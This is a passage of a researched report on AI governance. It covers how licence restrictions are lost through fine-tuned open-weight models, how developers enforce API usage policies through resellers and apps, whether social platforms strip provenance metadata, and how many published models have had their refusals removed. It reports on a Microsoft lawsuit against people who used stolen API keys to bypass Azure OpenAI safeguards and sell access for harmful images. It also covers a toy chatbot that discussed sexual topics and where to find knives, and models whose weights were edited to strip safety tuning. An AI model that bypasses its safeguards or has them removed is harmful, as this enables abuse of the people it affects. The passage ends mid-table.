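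Jewitt and colleagues warn that a licence may not cover reuse without its text and notices, leaving users open to a copyright claim. This is a fair warning for datasets and software, which copyright often protects. For weights, it depends on whether copyright protects them. If Henderson and Lemley are right, nobody needs permission to copy weights, so leaving out the text is harmless. A developer who labelled a model "MIT" would also look unreasonable if it sued somebody for relying on the label.

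### What a changed label leaves open

These researchers tracked what publishers declared but didn't observe what people did with the models. They therefore can't say how many, if any, of the 314 applications that dropped StarCoder's licence break its restrictions. An orchid app under the MIT licence, for example, doesn't violate a ban on military surveillance. A company could also copy every restriction onto its page and ignore them all.

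Licence labels can also be wrong. A publisher may choose a licence by mistake, and a scanner may fail to recognise one. Jewitt and colleagues found 765 different licence descriptions in their data and could classify only 270. A restriction can still apply after its label is lost, and Xu and colleagues note that a visible restriction may turn out to be unenforceable.

The audits suggest that by the time someone builds an application or a third-generation model, the original developer's prohibitions are often missing from the public record. That makes accidental violations more likely and gives deliberate violators an excuse. To find out how much misuse results, researchers would have to compare how people use similar models that did and didn't keep their original restrictions. Chae and colleagues call for such studies, though they expect cause and effect to be hard to establish.

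### Terms that software could track

Most proposals aim to have software pass on the terms, so that people don't have to remember to. The simplest is a licence checker, such as Jewitt and colleagues' LicenseRec, which compares a project's licence with those of the models and datasets it uses and suggests a compatible one. It could recommend a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. But it relies on declared licences, so it would have nothing to check on the fine-tuner's page. It also can't help a company that builds a paid product on a model licensed only for non-commercial use, because the company needs a different model, whatever licence it puts on the product.

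A *bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of everything that went into a piece of software, could supply some of the missing data. Two standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, already have formats for AI models and datasets, but Jewitt and colleagues say that no tool fills them in automatically for a whole AI supply chain. They want Hugging Face and GitHub to display the licences of a model's ancestors beside its own and to warn people when these conflict. Until then, people must check by hand, and the law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights*, advises companies to look into the licensing history of any weights they obtain through an intermediary.

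Hosting sites could go further and require a licence. Xu and colleagues simulated this using the *governance horizon*, the number of derivation steps after which at least 80% of derived models lack enough public information to tell which restrictions apply. The horizon is currently seven steps, but only 38% of models have enough information after just one.

One simulated rule had the site copy a parent's licence to any derived model that lacked one. Applying this rule to fewer than half of such models didn't move the horizon, because in many model families the original model has no licence to inherit. A rule that required every publisher to declare something worked better. Applying it to half of the unlabelled models moved the horizon to an average of 8.5 steps, and applying it to three-quarters moved the average to 19.8, though the results at that level varied widely.

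Under the second rule, the simulation treated a model as restricted when it had nothing to inherit. This completed the record but gave some models restrictions that nobody chose. A real site would have to ask the publisher, who might pick the first option on the list, as many seem to do with "MIT".

Displaying the terms also doesn't make anyone agree to them. To solve the legal problem in the orchid example, the hosting site would have to show the original licence on the fine-tuner's page and make the app firm accept it before downloading. If the agreement named the developer as a party, the developer could sue the firm directly, even without copyright in the weights. Chae and colleagues recommend such acceptance steps, along with a revised version of Apache 2.0 that includes a use policy. Their revised licence would no longer count as open source, and some courts might still hold that copyright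 law preempts parts of it. Anyone who got a copy from a friend or another website would avoid the acceptance step.

Xu and colleagues suggest storing a signed chain of licences in the weights themselves, or keeping a registry of which model came from which. Stored terms would survive simple copying, but they would survive fine-tuning only if the software that writes the new file copied them across, just as a photograph's credentials survive cropping only if the editing software preserves them. A registry would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to work out where an undeclared model came from. McDuff and colleagues mention *fingerprinting*, which identifies a model from its behaviour, as a possible aid.

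All of these tools track the terms, not whether people obey them. McDuff and colleagues, who support use restrictions, describe tools for checking compliance as "severely lacking". They built a generator that had produced 308 standardised licences by May 2025, each with a unique identifier, so software can already recognise the clauses. Judging compliance is much harder. One of their standard clauses forbids giving medical advice without accreditation, but makes an exception for supervision by a medical professional. A program could perhaps detect that a model had recommended a dose, and a watermark might show which model it was, but neither would reveal whether a doctor had checked the answer. The developer would need to see how the clinic used the model, and many organisations choose open-weight models so that no outside company can see their data.

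## Usage policies passed on through API resellers and apps

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can enforce its terms by cutting off a customer's access, which a publisher of downloadable weights cannot do. OpenAI and Anthropic hold business customers responsible for what their users do, restrict resale, and approve looser safeguards case by case. Their terms are weaker on provenance marks, and both companies have wide discretion over whether to act on a breach.

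Suppose the firm behind the phone app switches from the open-weight orchid model to a closed one, which it pays to use through the developer's API, the interface that lets one program send requests to another. Each request carries a key, a secret code that identifies the firm's account. The firm never holds the weights, so it can't retrain them on its own computers. It accepted the developer's terms when it opened the account, so the developer can rely on a contract even if copyright doesn't protect the weights. If the firm breaks the terms, the developer can cancel the key, which stops the app from making pictures.

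### What the customer must pass on

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require a customer "and its Users" to follow Anthropic's policies. The terms took effect on 17 June 2025, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version effective 12 November 2026, also covers the end users of products built on Claude, the company's model.

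Anthropic's terms require an app builder to warn users that factual statements in the output may be false, but not to copy the usage policy into its own terms of service. A person using the app may therefore never see the policy, and it's doubtful that she has agreed to it. That matters less than it would for downloaded weights, because Anthropic can suspend the app builder's access if it reasonably believes that any of the app's users is breaking the rules.

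Similarly, under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, a customer "will not, and will not permit End Users to" violate OpenAI's policies or bypass its safety mitigations. The customer is also responsible for everything people do through its app and must cover OpenAI's legal costs if the app leads to a claim. The current agreement dates from 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. A version for US government buyers, approved on 30 April 2026, repeats the May 2025 restrictions word for word, so the standard agreement probably still contains them.

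Anthropic's policy requires some notices to reach the public. A consumer chatbot must disclose that it is an AI at the start of each session or in the product's interface. If an app gives someone individual legal or medical advice, a qualified person must review the advice first, and the recipient must be told that AI helped produce it. Neither notice has to name Anthropic or Claude, so someone harmed by an app may not know which developer to complain to.

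### What an approved customer may relax

Customers can always add their own restrictions, but they usually need permission to loosen those set by the model developer. Anthropic's customers can apply for access with "adjusted safeguards" through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic may also agree to different use restrictions with some government customers. In 2025, Google let developers using its Gemini API adjust the filters for categories such as harassment and sexually explicit content themselves, but not the protections against content that endangers children.

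OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, allow case-by-case exceptions that apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions. Unlike the policies' restrictions, which apply to everyone down the chain, these exceptions do not flow down. A hospital with an exception, for example, couldn't pass it on to a company that builds an app for patients.

These programmes partly address the complaint about over-refusal. A security team that gets refusals when analysing malware on its ordinary account can apply for one that permits the work, and the developer can withdraw that permission later. The team has to identify itself and accept the developer's judgement, and critics of developers' control object to these conditions.

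Some safeguards are optional, but API customers who skip them can lose legal protection. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, promise to cover API customers against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property. The promise lapses if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant filtering or safety features. This gives companies concerned about such claims a reason to leave the filters on. The promise doesn't help people harassed with the output, because it covers only intellectual property claims.

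### Who may resell access

Anthropic lets customers build products on Claude but forbids them to resell the service "except as expressly approved". Its usage policy also bans services that send requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product is making them. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement bars customers from reselling or leasing access to an account and from buying, selling or transferring API keys.

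OpenAI's November policy is more specific about intermediaries. It requires "prior review and approval" for a "model-access intermediary platform" or any other service that lets third parties directly access OpenAI's models. An application doesn't need approval merely because it uses a model to power its features. The orchid app therefore doesn't need approval if its users press a button and receive a flower. The firm would need approval if it started selling other companies an interface that forwards whatever they write.

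A general chat app that offers a choice of five companies' models is harder to classify. Its users type freely and get the model's answer mostly unchanged, which looks like direct access, but the app's maker could call chat a feature of its product. The policy doesn't define "directly" or list the conditions an approved intermediary must impose on its own customers. OpenAI can set such conditions in each approval, where outsiders can't see them.

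Both companies also restrict what customers do with the output. OpenAI bans using it to train models meant as substitutes for its own, because such training can transfer a model's capabilities "without carrying those safeguards over". Anthropic bans training any AI model on Claude's output without authorisation. OpenAI's safety reason is sound, since a model trained on another's answers may not learn its refusals. But its ban depends on whether the new model would compete with OpenAI, so it applies to rivals regardless of how good their safeguards are. And if a customer publishes its output, someone who never agreed to the terms can collect it.

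### Marks on pictures and voices

According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance*, images made through the company's API carry both Content Credentials and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind.

The clearest contractual duty to keep marks of AI origin applies to synthetic voices. A customer that uses OpenAI's tool for creating voices from text prompts must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, "must not intentionally remove or alter" OpenAI's indicators of AI origin, and must bind its own users to the same rules, which makes this a true flow-down clause. The ban on removal doesn't cover accidental loss.

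The November service terms have no clause for images matching the one for voices. OpenAI could argue that a provenance mark is a "safeguard" that its usage policies forbid people to circumvent. A customer could answer that OpenAI spelled out the duty for voices but not for images. OpenAI has also promised under the EU's Code of Practice to ban intentional removal of metadata. It could keep that promise by putting the ban in its API documentation, which the service terms require customers and their users to follow.

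A rule against removing provenance marks would be hard to enforce. OpenAI can see the prompt and the picture it sends back, but not what the app does next. If the app saves a smaller copy without metadata, OpenAI's traffic looks the same as if the app had kept every mark. Controlling the server therefore helps a model developer much more with harmful requests than with lost provenance. To find the loss, somebody has to use the app, download a picture and check it. OpenAI's public checking tool makes that easy for anyone who knows that the app runs on OpenAI's models.

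California's notice procedure may not fill the gap, because it applies to a licensee that has modified the AI system, and this firm has altered only the finished pictures.

### Theft, breach and permission

A rented model can lack safeguards because someone stole access, a customer broke its contract, or the developer agreed to remove them. The table applies these three explanations to the phone app's maker and two others.

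| What happened | Who agreed to the developer's terms | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the app firm's leaked key to make abusive pictures | The firm, but not the thief | Cancel the key; sue the thief under computer-crime law |
| The app firm invites users to make pictures that the policy forbids | The firm | Warn, limit or suspend it; claim for breach |
| A verified security company gets fuller answers about malware | The company, with added conditions | Withdraw the permission if the company exceeds it |

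In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had used API keys stolen from paying customers to access its Azure OpenAI Service, bypassed the service's safeguards, and sold access to others along with instructions for making harmful images. Microsoft's claims included violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, trademark law and a federal racketeering statute, as well as trespass and interference with its business.

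The court let Microsoft seize a website that the network relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft amended its complaint to name four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but did not name them because of possible criminal investigations. It described a small supply chain in which some members created the tools, others adapted and sold them, and buyers used them to make images, including sexual pictures of celebrities. By the end of that month the court had not ruled on whether anyone was liable.

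Microsoft relied mainly on laws against intrusion because the resellers had no permission to pass anything on. A stricter usage policy wouldn't have stopped them. But contracts do affect how carefully customers guard their keys. Anthropic, for example, makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts and requires them to report a compromised account promptly.

When a paying customer breaches a usage policy, withdrawing access can work within days. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, then seeking the Democratic nomination for US president. OpenAI's rules prohibited political campaigning and impersonation without consent. The bot told users that it was an AI, but its purpose still broke the rules.

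In November 2025 OpenAI suspended the toymaker FoloToy. The consumer group US PIRG Education Fund had found that FoloToy's talking teddy bear would discuss sexual subjects and explain where to find knives and matches. FoloToy took the bear off sale, then resumed sales later that month, saying it had strengthened the safeguards.

In both cases OpenAI acted after outsiders drew attention to the product, even though the requests passed through its own servers. This is awkward because OpenAI's current usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing", which on a strict reading might cover a consumer group that tests an app built on its models. Public examples of a developer cutting off a customer for losing provenance marks are much harder to find, which is consistent with how little of that loss a developer can see.

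### Where the developer's view ends

Developers also sell access through cloud companies, where they may see much less of what users do. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* state that its technology gives it no access to customers' inputs or outputs on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, except for models it designates as "Covered Models". For these, it may keep and review inputs and outputs, even if it had promised a customer not to retain the data. The cloud company may do its own monitoring, as Microsoft did when it sued over access to OpenAI's models, so a longer chain can add another enforcer while hiding users from the developer.

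Resellers can hide users even when the developer sees every request. Suppose an approved reseller serves 200 apps of equal size through one account, and 2% of the requests from one app break the rules. They make up

0.02 × 1/200 = 0.0001,

or 0.01% of the account's traffic. With an account of its own, the app would stand out at 2%. A monitor that flags individual requests might still catch them, but one that looks for unusual accounts probably wouldn't. If the developer then suspended the whole account, 199 other apps would lose service because of one. It would do better to require a separate label for each app's requests, so that it could tell the reseller which one to remove.

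Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, if an end user breaks the terms, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that user's account, and may suspend it itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. Anthropic can suspend only part of a customer's service. It must normally give 30 days' notice and a chance to fix a breach before full termination, but suspension doesn't require that wait, so it can be far quicker than California's notice procedure.

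### Reasons not to cut a customer off

If a suspended customer moves to a competitor or runs an open-weight model, the developer loses the revenue and the misuse continues. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes how quickly developers compete for dissatisfied customers. In May 2026, Anthropic readmitted outside agent tools to its paid plans but metered their use separately, which gave OpenAI an opening to attract customers who disliked the change. That dispute was about the cost of computing, not safety, but a developer considering suspending a large customer would also risk losing business to a competitor.

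Competition can also make a developer too quick to cut off a customer. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude, amid reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. A developer can use its power to suspend access to enforce a use policy or to keep a model from a rival's customers, which is a reason to want published grounds for suspension and a route of appeal. OpenAI allows appeals against its policy decisions. Otherwise, most disputes under either company's business terms go to arbitration, which leaves few public rulings for other customers to rely on.

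A powerful customer may be able to negotiate away the threat of suspension. The version of OpenAI's agreement approved for the US government keeps the ban on bypassing safety mitigations but leaves out OpenAI's right to suspend a customer for breaching its policies. OpenAI can suspend an agency's access only if the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency, so it loses its quickest means of enforcing the ban. Federal contracting rules may explain the change, since the agreement also sends disputes through the government's own procedure.

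In February 2026 the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its usage restrictions, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which warned that federal buyers might face restrictions on purchasing Anthropic's products. Few app builders could do comparable harm to a developer, so a small firm that breaks the same rule has much more reason to expect a suspension.

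## Whether platforms keep provenance data

Large social platforms label more AI content than they did in 2025, but the available tests suggest that most still strip provenance data from the files people upload. From January 2027, California will forbid platforms from knowingly stripping this data where they can technically avoid it. Most research on the subject measures labels, which don't show whether a platform keeps the data, because it can read a credential, show a label and then discard the credential.

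### Four meanings of adoption

A company that says it has adopted Content Credentials may mean that it has joined C2PA, that its tools attach credentials to new files, that it keeps credentials on uploaded files, or that it shows users a label. A company can do any one of these without the others.

Meta, for example, sits on C2PA's steering committee, but in March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found that Meta's image and video generator did not seem to attach Content Credentials. TikTok joined the same committee in July, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Twitter was a member until Elon Musk bought it and renamed it X.

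A platform can also strip the data and still label the content, as YouTube did in a 2025 test described below. Conversely, a file-sharing service that passes files on unchanged keeps their credentials, even if it never shows anyone what they contain.

A platform may read a credential without showing users a label. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. According to Meta's help page, content with signals of AI modification gets no label on the post itself, so viewers have to open a menu to see that information.

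In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied the policies of 40 platforms. Nine, including Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, said they detect AI content by looking for marks that the generating tool attached. A platform could do this and still delete every mark it finds.

### Indicator's two audits

In its first audit, in autumn 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

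For the second audit, in March 2026, Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Whether a file got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device used to upload it and the platform.

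Indicator reports that every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit. The improvement is believable, but its size is uncertain because the first audit included videos from TikTok's own generator, while the second used only the other three companies' tools. TikTok's progress is the clearest, since it went from labelling none of the other companies' videos to labelling about a third of their content.

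A platform's score can depend almost entirely on which AI tools made the test files. In the second audit, LinkedIn recognised every file from Google and OpenAI and none from Meta, according to the press-standards body IPTC (2026). LinkedIn scored 67%, which is what it would score if each company's tools made a third of the files. If half the files had come from Meta, the same software would have scored 50%.

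### Why platforms missed the marks

IPTC traces many of the failures to differences in how the AI companies mark their images. Meta put a standard IPTC field called Digital Source Type into the image's ordinary metadata. Google and OpenAI used the same vocabulary but placed it inside a signed C2PA manifest, and they followed different versions of the C2PA specification.

The platforms then checked different metadata. In March, Instagram seemed to read the IPTC field but not C2PA manifests, and LinkedIn did the opposite. Pinterest checked for both, but its software could interpret only OpenAI's simpler manifests, so it missed Google's. Pinterest and LinkedIn therefore got the same score but failed on different companies' files.

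IPTC proposes that AI companies write the statement in both places, which would have let both Instagram and LinkedIn find it. This wouldn't solve every problem with C2PA. Golaszewski's security analysis found that checking tools that conform to the specification can still give inconsistent results, and that C2PA's conformance programme certified products without technical review. A certificate of conformance is therefore weak evidence that two products will read the same file the same way.

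### A wider test in September 2026

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested ten AI tools on 21 September. They asked each tool for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Not every tool made both, so they got 17 files. Fifteen files had machine-readable marks. The researchers posted them from an empty account and checked for labels after 24 hours.

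The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. Six of Instagram's 14 labels were apparently only in the post's description, where a viewer has to look for them.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
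| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8 videos) |

The two columns used different tools, but five of the September files came from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies in Indicator's audit. Instagram labelled all five. If it had still been labelling one file in seven, and each file were an independent trial, the chance of this would be

(1/7)⁵ = 1/16,807.

Files from the same company tend to succeed or fail together, so it might be fairer to count three trials instead of five. That gives a probability of 1 in 343, so luck is still an unlikely explanation. Instagram had almost certainly changed its software since March.

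Mismatched formats still caused problems. TikTok labelled both files from Google's Gemini and neither from OpenAI, although all four had valid C2PA credentials. X labelled files from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway but none from Adobe or the video editor CapCut, whose credentials were also valid. X also labelled none of the files from the generators Kling and HappyHorse, which had a different kind of mark, a metadata entry named "AIGC" that appears to follow the Chinese labelling standard.

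Some labels didn't depend on metadata. YouTube labelled a video from the generator Luma even though the video had only a visible watermark. YouTube may have used the internal detection system it introduced in May 2026.

AI content probably gets labelled less often in ordinary use than in these tests, because the researchers uploaded files with their marks intact. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected public posts by searching for terms such as "war", "storm" and "politician", and three of the researchers examined 400 of these posts by hand. They identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 had a platform label. The other 29 may have lacked labels because their creators removed the marks or used tools that add none, or because the platforms missed the marks.

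### What survives an upload

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) directly tested whether platforms keep provenance data. The newspaper made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials stating that AI had made it. It then posted the clip on eight platforms using their default settings.

All eight platforms removed the credential from the video. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, adding the words "Altered or synthetic content" to the description without mentioning AI. One clip can't show how a platform treats images or other companies' credentials, but this result suggests that platforms normally stripped credentials from video at the time.

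Rijsbosch and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale by downloading their September posts and checking the files again. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still detect. They could download only Reels from Instagram and only images from X. For YouTube, they had to use the uploader's own account tools, which may not produce the same file a viewer would save.

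When TikTok labelled a post, it wrote its own AI mark into the downloaded file, both in the ordinary metadata and as a Content Credential. The other three platforms mostly did not do this. Someone who reposts the video elsewhere uploads TikTok's mark with it. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that labels stay with content when people reshare it, so TikTok's practice is closer to the recommendation than a label shown only on TikTok would be.

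But TikTok's mark doesn't fully replace the original. Unless it links to the earlier credential, the file no longer shows which company's model made the video or when. TikTok also adds the mark only to content it has labelled, so the OpenAI files it failed to recognise would presumably leave TikTok with neither mark.

Neither test included a genuine photograph with credentials from a camera. A photojournalist who wants to prove that a picture is real depends on platforms keeping those credentials even more than a viewer of AI content does, because an AI label cannot show that a picture is real.

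### How rare credentials are on news sites

IPTC also crawls news websites every month. *C2PA content credentials* (IPTC, 2026) reports that 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had a C2PA manifest in the results for 1 July 2026. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two, so none had a camera maker's signature. In one case the signature was valid but the image had changed after signing, which IPTC says typically happens when a content delivery network re-encodes a picture.

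The crawl covers news publishers, not social media. It checks only the lead picture in up to 20 recent articles from each publisher, according to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026). Lead pictures are the most likely on a page to keep their metadata, so the share of all news images that keep it may be even lower.

The figure can't show how often publishers strip credentials, because it combines two rates. If 22% of the pictures had arrived with credentials and publishers had kept 1% of those, the crawl would have found

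0.22 × 0.01 = 0.0022,

or 0.22%. It would have found the same if only 0.22% of pictures had ever had credentials and publishers had kept them all. IPTC acknowledges that a single check of the published page can hardly distinguish stripping from never attaching.

Probably few photographs are given provenance credentials, and few of those credentials survive publication. In 2025 PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* found that almost no photographs published online had credentials, partly because camera makers had been slow to add them. In IPTC's September 2026 crawl, 89.3% of images had no embedded metadata. Publishing software that strips all metadata would remove credentials too.

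IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports that the share with credentials had risen to 0.54% of 7,350 images by 1 November. That is about 40 images, so a change at a few publishers could account for the increase.

Publishers' record with older kinds of metadata shows that they can fix the problem. A 2019 study by the company IMATAG found no credit information in USA Today's images, and IPTC's latest comparison found it in 95% of the lead pictures sampled. The Washington Post, which had exposed stripping by social platforms, went from credits in 31% of its images in IMATAG's study to no embedded metadata in any that IPTC sampled. Across four crawls in 2026, nine publishers went from no metadata to some, and 18 went from some to none.

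### Why the data disappears

Platforms rarely show people the original uploaded file. Their software decodes a picture into pixels, makes copies at several sizes and encodes each copy as a new file. Video goes through a similar process. Metadata, including provenance credentials, is separate from the pixels, so it is lost unless engineers set up the software to copy it to the new file.

Saving bandwidth is a reasonable excuse for stripping provenance data from small files. A 10-kilobyte credential, for example, would add two-thirds to the size of a 15-kilobyte thumbnail but only 0.5% to a 2-megabyte photograph. IPTC accepts that publishers may want to strip metadata from small images for this reason, but encourages them to keep it on large ones. The excuse is weaker still for TikTok, which writes its own credential into downloaded files and so has already accepted the extra bytes.

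Privacy is a better reason to delete some metadata. A photograph's metadata can show where someone took it, and in a presentation, IPTC (2019) listed protecting sources among the reasons metadata goes missing. But a platform can delete the location and keep a statement that AI made the picture, as California's law allows. The privacy argument for deleting all metadata is strongest when software can't tell the two apart, but large platforms already read the AI statement to label posts.

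Incompatible versions explain missed labels better than they explain stripping. A platform has to interpret a manifest to turn it into a label, and the failures in March closely followed differences in format. A platform can copy a manifest into a new file without interpreting it. Issuing an updated manifest that links to the old one does require some interpretation, so version differences may account for part of the loss in that case.

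No platform has published what preserving provenance data would cost. At least one content delivery network already updates credentials automatically, so a company the size of Meta or Google could presumably afford it. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will. IPTC promotes metadata standards, but the September results support his claim. Within six months, Instagram went from labelling one image in seven to labelling every file from the same three companies.

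The evidence best fits the explanation that platforms have little incentive to keep provenance data. A preserved credential mostly helps people who take the file elsewhere, while a label gives the platform something visible to show regulators and users. But labels can also reduce engagement, according to studies cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues, so platforms have some commercial reason to add few of them.

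Companies also wait for each other to adopt credentials. Camera makers told PetaPixel that they were waiting for news publications to adopt them, and publications were waiting for more cameras to support them. Similarly, a social platform gains little by preserving credentials if few uploads have any, and a photographer gains little by attaching credentials that every platform removes. A legal duty could break this deadlock by requiring platforms to preserve credentials before most uploads have them.

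### Announcements before January 2027

The platforms' recent announcements are mostly about labels. On 2 December 2026, Meta said that realistic AI-made images, video and audio on Instagram and Facebook must have a label, and that it would limit the reach of posts without one. It will stop recommending accounts to new people if they repeatedly break the rule. Creators can ask for a review if Meta makes a mistake. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), which describes the change, mentions no promise to preserve metadata.

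In November, X was testing a way to automatically detect and tag posts that may be AI-made, according to Hutchinson's *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026). TikTok's July announcement covered its seat at C2PA, detection, and a guide to recognising AI content.

These measures would help with California's duty to show users provenance information, but a platform could adopt all of them and still strip the provenance data from every file. Meta's rule also puts the burden of labeling on creators. If Instagram removes the mark from a video and someone else downloads and reposts it, that person may not know it needs a label.

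### How to show that removal is knowing

An upload test like The Washington Post's proves that a platform removes credentials, but not that it does so knowingly. Evidence that the platform's system read a credential before discarding it would be much stronger proof of knowledge under California's ban.

A tester could use matched pairs to check whether a platform reads provenance metadata and then discards it. Suppose she makes 50 AI pictures with credentials, copies each one without the metadata, and posts the two sets from separate accounts. The pixels are identical, so a detector that analyzes the image, or a watermark in it, should give the same result for both copies. If the platform labels 46 of the pictures that have credentials and three of the copies that don't, the metadata must account for most of the difference. If those 46 pictures no longer have their credentials when she downloads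 them, the platform has read the credentials and then removed them.

The September test comes close to this for TikTok. TikTok names only two detection methods, its own AI effects and C2PA metadata, and it labelled videos from Grok, Gemini and Adobe, all of which had C2PA credentials. But it also labelled videos from Kling and HappyHorse, whose files had no credentials that the researchers could verify, so it must use other methods too. Without bare copies for comparison, nobody outside TikTok can be sure which signal triggered a particular label.

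A second test would address the excuse that resizing a picture makes losing its credential unavoidable. The tester would upload a picture already in the format and size the platform serves. If the copy that comes back has the same pixels but no credential, resizing didn't cause the loss.

The two tests together would show only what the software does. To show what people at the company knew, a public lawyer could look for engineering documents, complaints, or a setting that someone had deliberately left on. The Washington Post asked the companies about its findings in October 2025, and a Google spokesperson replied that adoption would "take time". A platform in the Post's test that still strips credentials in January 2027 will find it hard to claim that it did not know about the problem.

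### Whether watermarks make up for lost metadata

Watermarks did better than metadata in the September test. The marks that survived the platforms' processing were the ones Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could detect, and Google's tool looks for the SynthID watermark. Social platforms' compression and resizing need not destroy such a mark.

But only four of the 17 files had a SynthID watermark (two from Gemini and one each from OpenAI and Runway). The other 11 files with machine-readable marks had only metadata, as far as the researchers' tools could detect. Once a platform removed that metadata, later viewers would have nothing to check except, in some cases, a visible logo.

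Watermarks can also fail after ordinary edits. In July 2026 Reuters tested Meta's new detection tool, which looks for an invisible watermark called Content Seal, on 40 pictures from Meta's Muse Image model. Hiru News' *Meta's AI detector fails on cropped AI images* (2026) reports that the tool verified all 40 originals but failed on 22 (55%) after Reuters cropped the pictures to between a third and a half of their original size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. Reuters tested only the detector, so the result doesn't show how often Instagram or Facebook labels cropped pictures.

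The same crops would have broken the hard binding of every Content Credential, so a watermark that survives 45% of the time is still a useful backup. But a surviving Content Seal on its own shows only that Meta's model made the picture.

Anyone checking a file also needs the right detector. In 2025 the public could not use OpenAI's or Google's detectors for their video watermarks, according to The Washington Post. By September 2026 both companies offered free checks, though OpenAI's accepted only images. Even negative results from every company's tool don't prove that a picture is genuine.

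*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes embedding a hidden signal in pictures to identify the users who made them, so that investigators could trace harmful material after a platform had stripped the metadata. The signal would also make permanent the kind of identifying data that worries privacy advocates.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using credentials alongside watermarks, logs and contractual promises, because a credential is "silent when absent". The watermarks in these tests cannot replace credentials on genuine photographs, since AI companies add them to AI output. If a platform strips the credentials from a photojournalist's picture, checking for SynthID or Content Seal cannot restore her evidence that a camera took it.

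## How often safety tuning is removed, and what model hosting sites do about it

People have published thousands of open-weight models modified to remove refusals, though these make up well under 1% of the models on Hugging Face. In tests, these models answer most harmful requests. Some criminals use them, but nobody has measured how much harm they add. Developers don't yet know how to make refusals survive a determined attempt to remove them. Hosting sites could limit the spread of these models, but they mostly judge a model by its purpose and act after somebody complains.

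### How many models there are

In the study published in October 2025, Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words suggesting that a model had lost its safeguards. By 9 September 2025, Sokhansanj had found 8,608 repositories (pages where people publish a model's files) from 1,303 accounts. The keywords included "uncensored" and "unsafe", but also "roleplay" and "unlock", which could describe a model that still refuses as often as before.

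The search would also miss any model whose publisher used none of the words. Keyword counts therefore mostly measure removal that people advertise, and they miss accidental losses like that of the orchid fine-tuner, who weakened her model's refusals without knowing it.

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the company 10a Labs searched for a longer list of terms, added everything from 15 prolific publishers, and had a language model sort the 17,727 results. The language model classified 30.3% as irrelevant, which gives some idea of how often keyword searches return the wrong repositories. If the same share of Sokhansanj's repositories were irrelevant, about 6,000 would remain, but the two searches used different keywords and filters. 10a Labs also didn't check the sorting against human judgement.

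Of the results it kept, 3,471 were original models that somebody had modified to remove refusals. Another 8,164 were compressed copies, most of which other people had made so the models would run on ordinary computers. Counting the copies more than triples the number of models. The rest were 547 merged models and 178 training datasets.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, got a higher figure by tracing how models and datasets derive from one another. They counted any model without safeguards, including popular base models that never had safety tuning. Their list also includes R1 1776, which Perplexity retrained to answer questions China censors.

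In May 2026 NPR reported that Hugging Face had more than 6,000 models modified by one method, which edits the weights directly, up from about 600 in 2024. The 2026 figure probably includes copies, since it is much higher than 10a Labs' count of original models modified by all methods combined.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
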